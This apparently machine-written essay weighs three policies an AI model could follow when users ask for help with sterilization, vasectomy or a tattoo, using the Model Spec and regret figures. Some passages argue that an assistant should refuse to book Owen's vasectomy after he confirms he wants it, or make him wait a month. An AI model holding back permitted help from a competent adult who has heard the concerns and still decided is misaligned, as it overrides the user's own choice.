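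At every level, the assistant mainly needs to know that the request is informed, current and the user's own, so the last column doesn't list a number of years. Even if the user has held a preference for ten years, the assistant still needs a clear instruction.

An assistant doesn't need evidence of a stable preference before it explains the operation, because a woman who is only curious needs the facts as much as one who has decided. If it required a history of wanting the operation first, people would have to make up their minds before they could find out what they were choosing.

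An assistant should take more care when it uses websites and accounts on the user's behalf. Askell and colleagues hold a model to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user asked it to do. Suppose the woman's assistant has a note that she wants no children, and she tells it to "sort out my contraception". It could reasonably look for a clinic that offers every method, but it should not book a sterilization, even if that fits the note, because she hasn't asked for one.

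They also don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. Only a very cautious reading of this would rule out booking any surgery, since a consultation is easy to cancel and the operation comes later, after the surgeon has agreed to it and the woman has consented. But if she has paid a large non-refundable deposit, she may go through with the procedure for that reason, even if she has doubts the night before. The agent should look for a booking that she can cancel and tell her if there isn't one.

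Bookings can have side effects too. If the woman shares a calendar with her partner, he may learn of her plans from an appointment called "sterilization consultation" before she has told him. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec includes a principle of controlling and communicating side effects, which users can override. Here, following it would mean asking her before adding anything to the calendar.

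### The woman's letter

The 27-year-old woman has held her preference for ten years, so she would probably get her letter under any of the three views, though the conversations before it would differ a little.

If the assistant's policy is simply to help competent adults, it checks that the user knows the operation is permanent and asks what she wants the surgeon to know. It offers her the regret figures, and if she declines them, it moves on to the letter.

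An assistant that helps only when a preference has been stable has to ask about the user's history first. "When did this last come up in a real decision?" is a better question than "How long have you wanted this?" because a real decision is harder to invent. It would be enough for the user to describe the boyfriend she left at 23, or the IUD she had removed after a year of pain. If she answered "since March", this assistant would not write the letter she wanted. An assistant that helps any competent adult would ask what happened in March and then write it.

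An assistant that slows people down when regret is likely has no reason to stop a childless woman from being sterilized, provided it uses the regret rates for childless women. But it could easily rely only on the fact that young women often regret sterilization. It would then ask her to wait a year, as other people who thought they were being careful have already done.

The assistant needs to ask only two or three questions. The most useful are why she has ruled out reversible methods and whether anyone else wants the sterilization more than she does, since pressure from a partner was linked to regret in CREST. The assistant can also ask her to mention any pressure to the surgeon, who can see her alone.

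Under any of the three views, the letter should contain only what she says happened. If assistants write the same flawless letter for everyone, surgeons will stop learning anything from letters, and a woman with an unusually good history will lose one way to show it.

### A tattoo on Saturday

The man with the week-old design wants a tattoo artist who is free on Saturday. The information is harmless and easy to find, and he could walk into a studio without help. An assistant that helps any competent adult will give him some names, check that he has seen each artist's earlier work, perhaps mention that laser removal takes repeated sessions, and let him decide whether to book.

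If the assistant required a stable record of preference, it would have to refuse a user who wants a design he first saw last week, or tell him to come back in a month. Few people would accept that from a search tool, and he would probably use a different one. The requirement seems least plausible in a case like this, where the stakes are modest and the user can't have wanted the design for long.

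Trying a temporary version of the tattoo first is good advice, since with a guessed 10% chance of regret, a month's wait is worthwhile unless the user minds waiting a great deal. Only he knows how much he minds, so the assistant should mention the temporary tattoo once, ask whether there is a reason it has to be Saturday, and give him the names in the same message so that its help doesn't depend on his answer.

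If he also asks whether the design suits him, the assistant should answer honestly and not flatter him. It could say that the thin lines may blur with age, or that it can't judge how he will feel about the picture in ten years.

Suppose that he writes at one in the morning, with half the words misspelled, and wants the assistant to pay a non-refundable deposit immediately. On all three views, the assistant should wait until morning, because he may be temporarily unable to make a competent decision, he has no record of wanting this, and his chance of regret is well above average. The assistant can offer to keep the details and book the slot if he still wants it in the morning. If the slot is taken by then, he loses only a Saturday appointment.

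### A ten-year plan reversed overnight

The three views lead to different answers when a user's request conflicts with what they have said they wanted for years. Suppose Owen, 34, has said for ten years that he wants children. On Sunday his partner of six years leaves him. On Monday morning he asks his assistant to book a vasectomy at a clinic that can do the consultation and the operation in one visit on Thursday. He says he is sober, knows what the operation involves, and never wants to go through this again.

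Published regret rates for vasectomy are a poor guide to Owen's chance of regret. Most of the men studied had presumably been thinking about the operation for some time, and few can have wanted children the day before they asked for it. Owen's chance of regret must be much higher, but nobody knows by how much. If we guess that 40% of men in his position would regret the operation, and that half of those would change their minds within a month, then waiting a month would spare 20 men in 100 from regret. By the earlier formula, the wait is worthwhile if regretting the operation would be more than five times as bad for Owen as waiting. For the 27-year-old woman, regret had to be 167 times as bad as a year's wait.

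The wait would inconvenience him little, because he has just become single and condoms would be reasonably effective contraception if he met someone. If he has the vasectomy and changes his mind at 36, he might be able to have it reversed or use sperm he had frozen beforehand, but neither is certain to work.

An assistant that slows people down would therefore tell Owen that it would rather wait until next month to book the operation, and explain why. The case for delay is strongest here, because the doubt is about Owen himself and a few weeks could settle much of it. The delay still needs an end date. If he asks again after a month and still wants the operation, the assistant should book it.

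Requiring a stable record works much less well, though its defenders might think Owen is the person it should protect. They would have to say how long his new wish must last before it outweighs ten years of wanting children. Another ten years would be absurd. He might also have realized on Sunday night that he had only ever wanted children because his partner did, and that his relief was real. In that case his record was never good evidence of what he himself wanted, and the rule would protect a wish that wasn't his.

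If the assistant helps any competent adult, it first has to decide whether Owen is competent this morning. Heartbreak doesn't usually make people incompetent, and most people make good decisions in the week after a breakup, such as finding somewhere to live. But shock can stop someone from thinking about anything beyond the pain, and an assistant can't tell how severe the shock is from a few lines of text. That is a reason to want a human check, which the Thursday booking would limit to a single visit.

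The assistant could say something like, "You told me last year that you hoped to have children. That may have changed, but it has been one day. I can book a consultation this week and leave the operation for a separate visit." Owen would get a prompt appointment with someone who can look at him and ask about Sunday. The assistant should also mention freezing sperm and ask whether he has someone to talk to tonight. This respects his request better than a lecture on regret would. The assistant should quote his earlier statement only if its notes contain his own words and the date.

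If Owen replies that he has heard all this and still wants Thursday, the disagreement is real. An assistant following a rule about records refuses, while one following a rule about predicted regret insists that he wait the month. An assistant that helps any competent adult can give him the clinic's number and let him call, or make the booking and tell him how to cancel it. Giving him the number seems better, because it takes away none of his options and the clinic will at least hear from him before Thursday. A careful assistant can decline to make the booking for a man in his state without trying to stop him from making it himself.

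A breakup can also push someone towards the reversible option. Suppose the woman of 27 is due to have her operation next Tuesday, and after a breakup she asks the assistant to cancel it. Her ten-year record counts against her request, and her wish to cancel is only a few hours old. Under all three views, the assistant should still cancel, because she can book again but can't undo the operation. It may ask once whether she would rather move the date, since she could lose her place on a long waiting list by cancelling.
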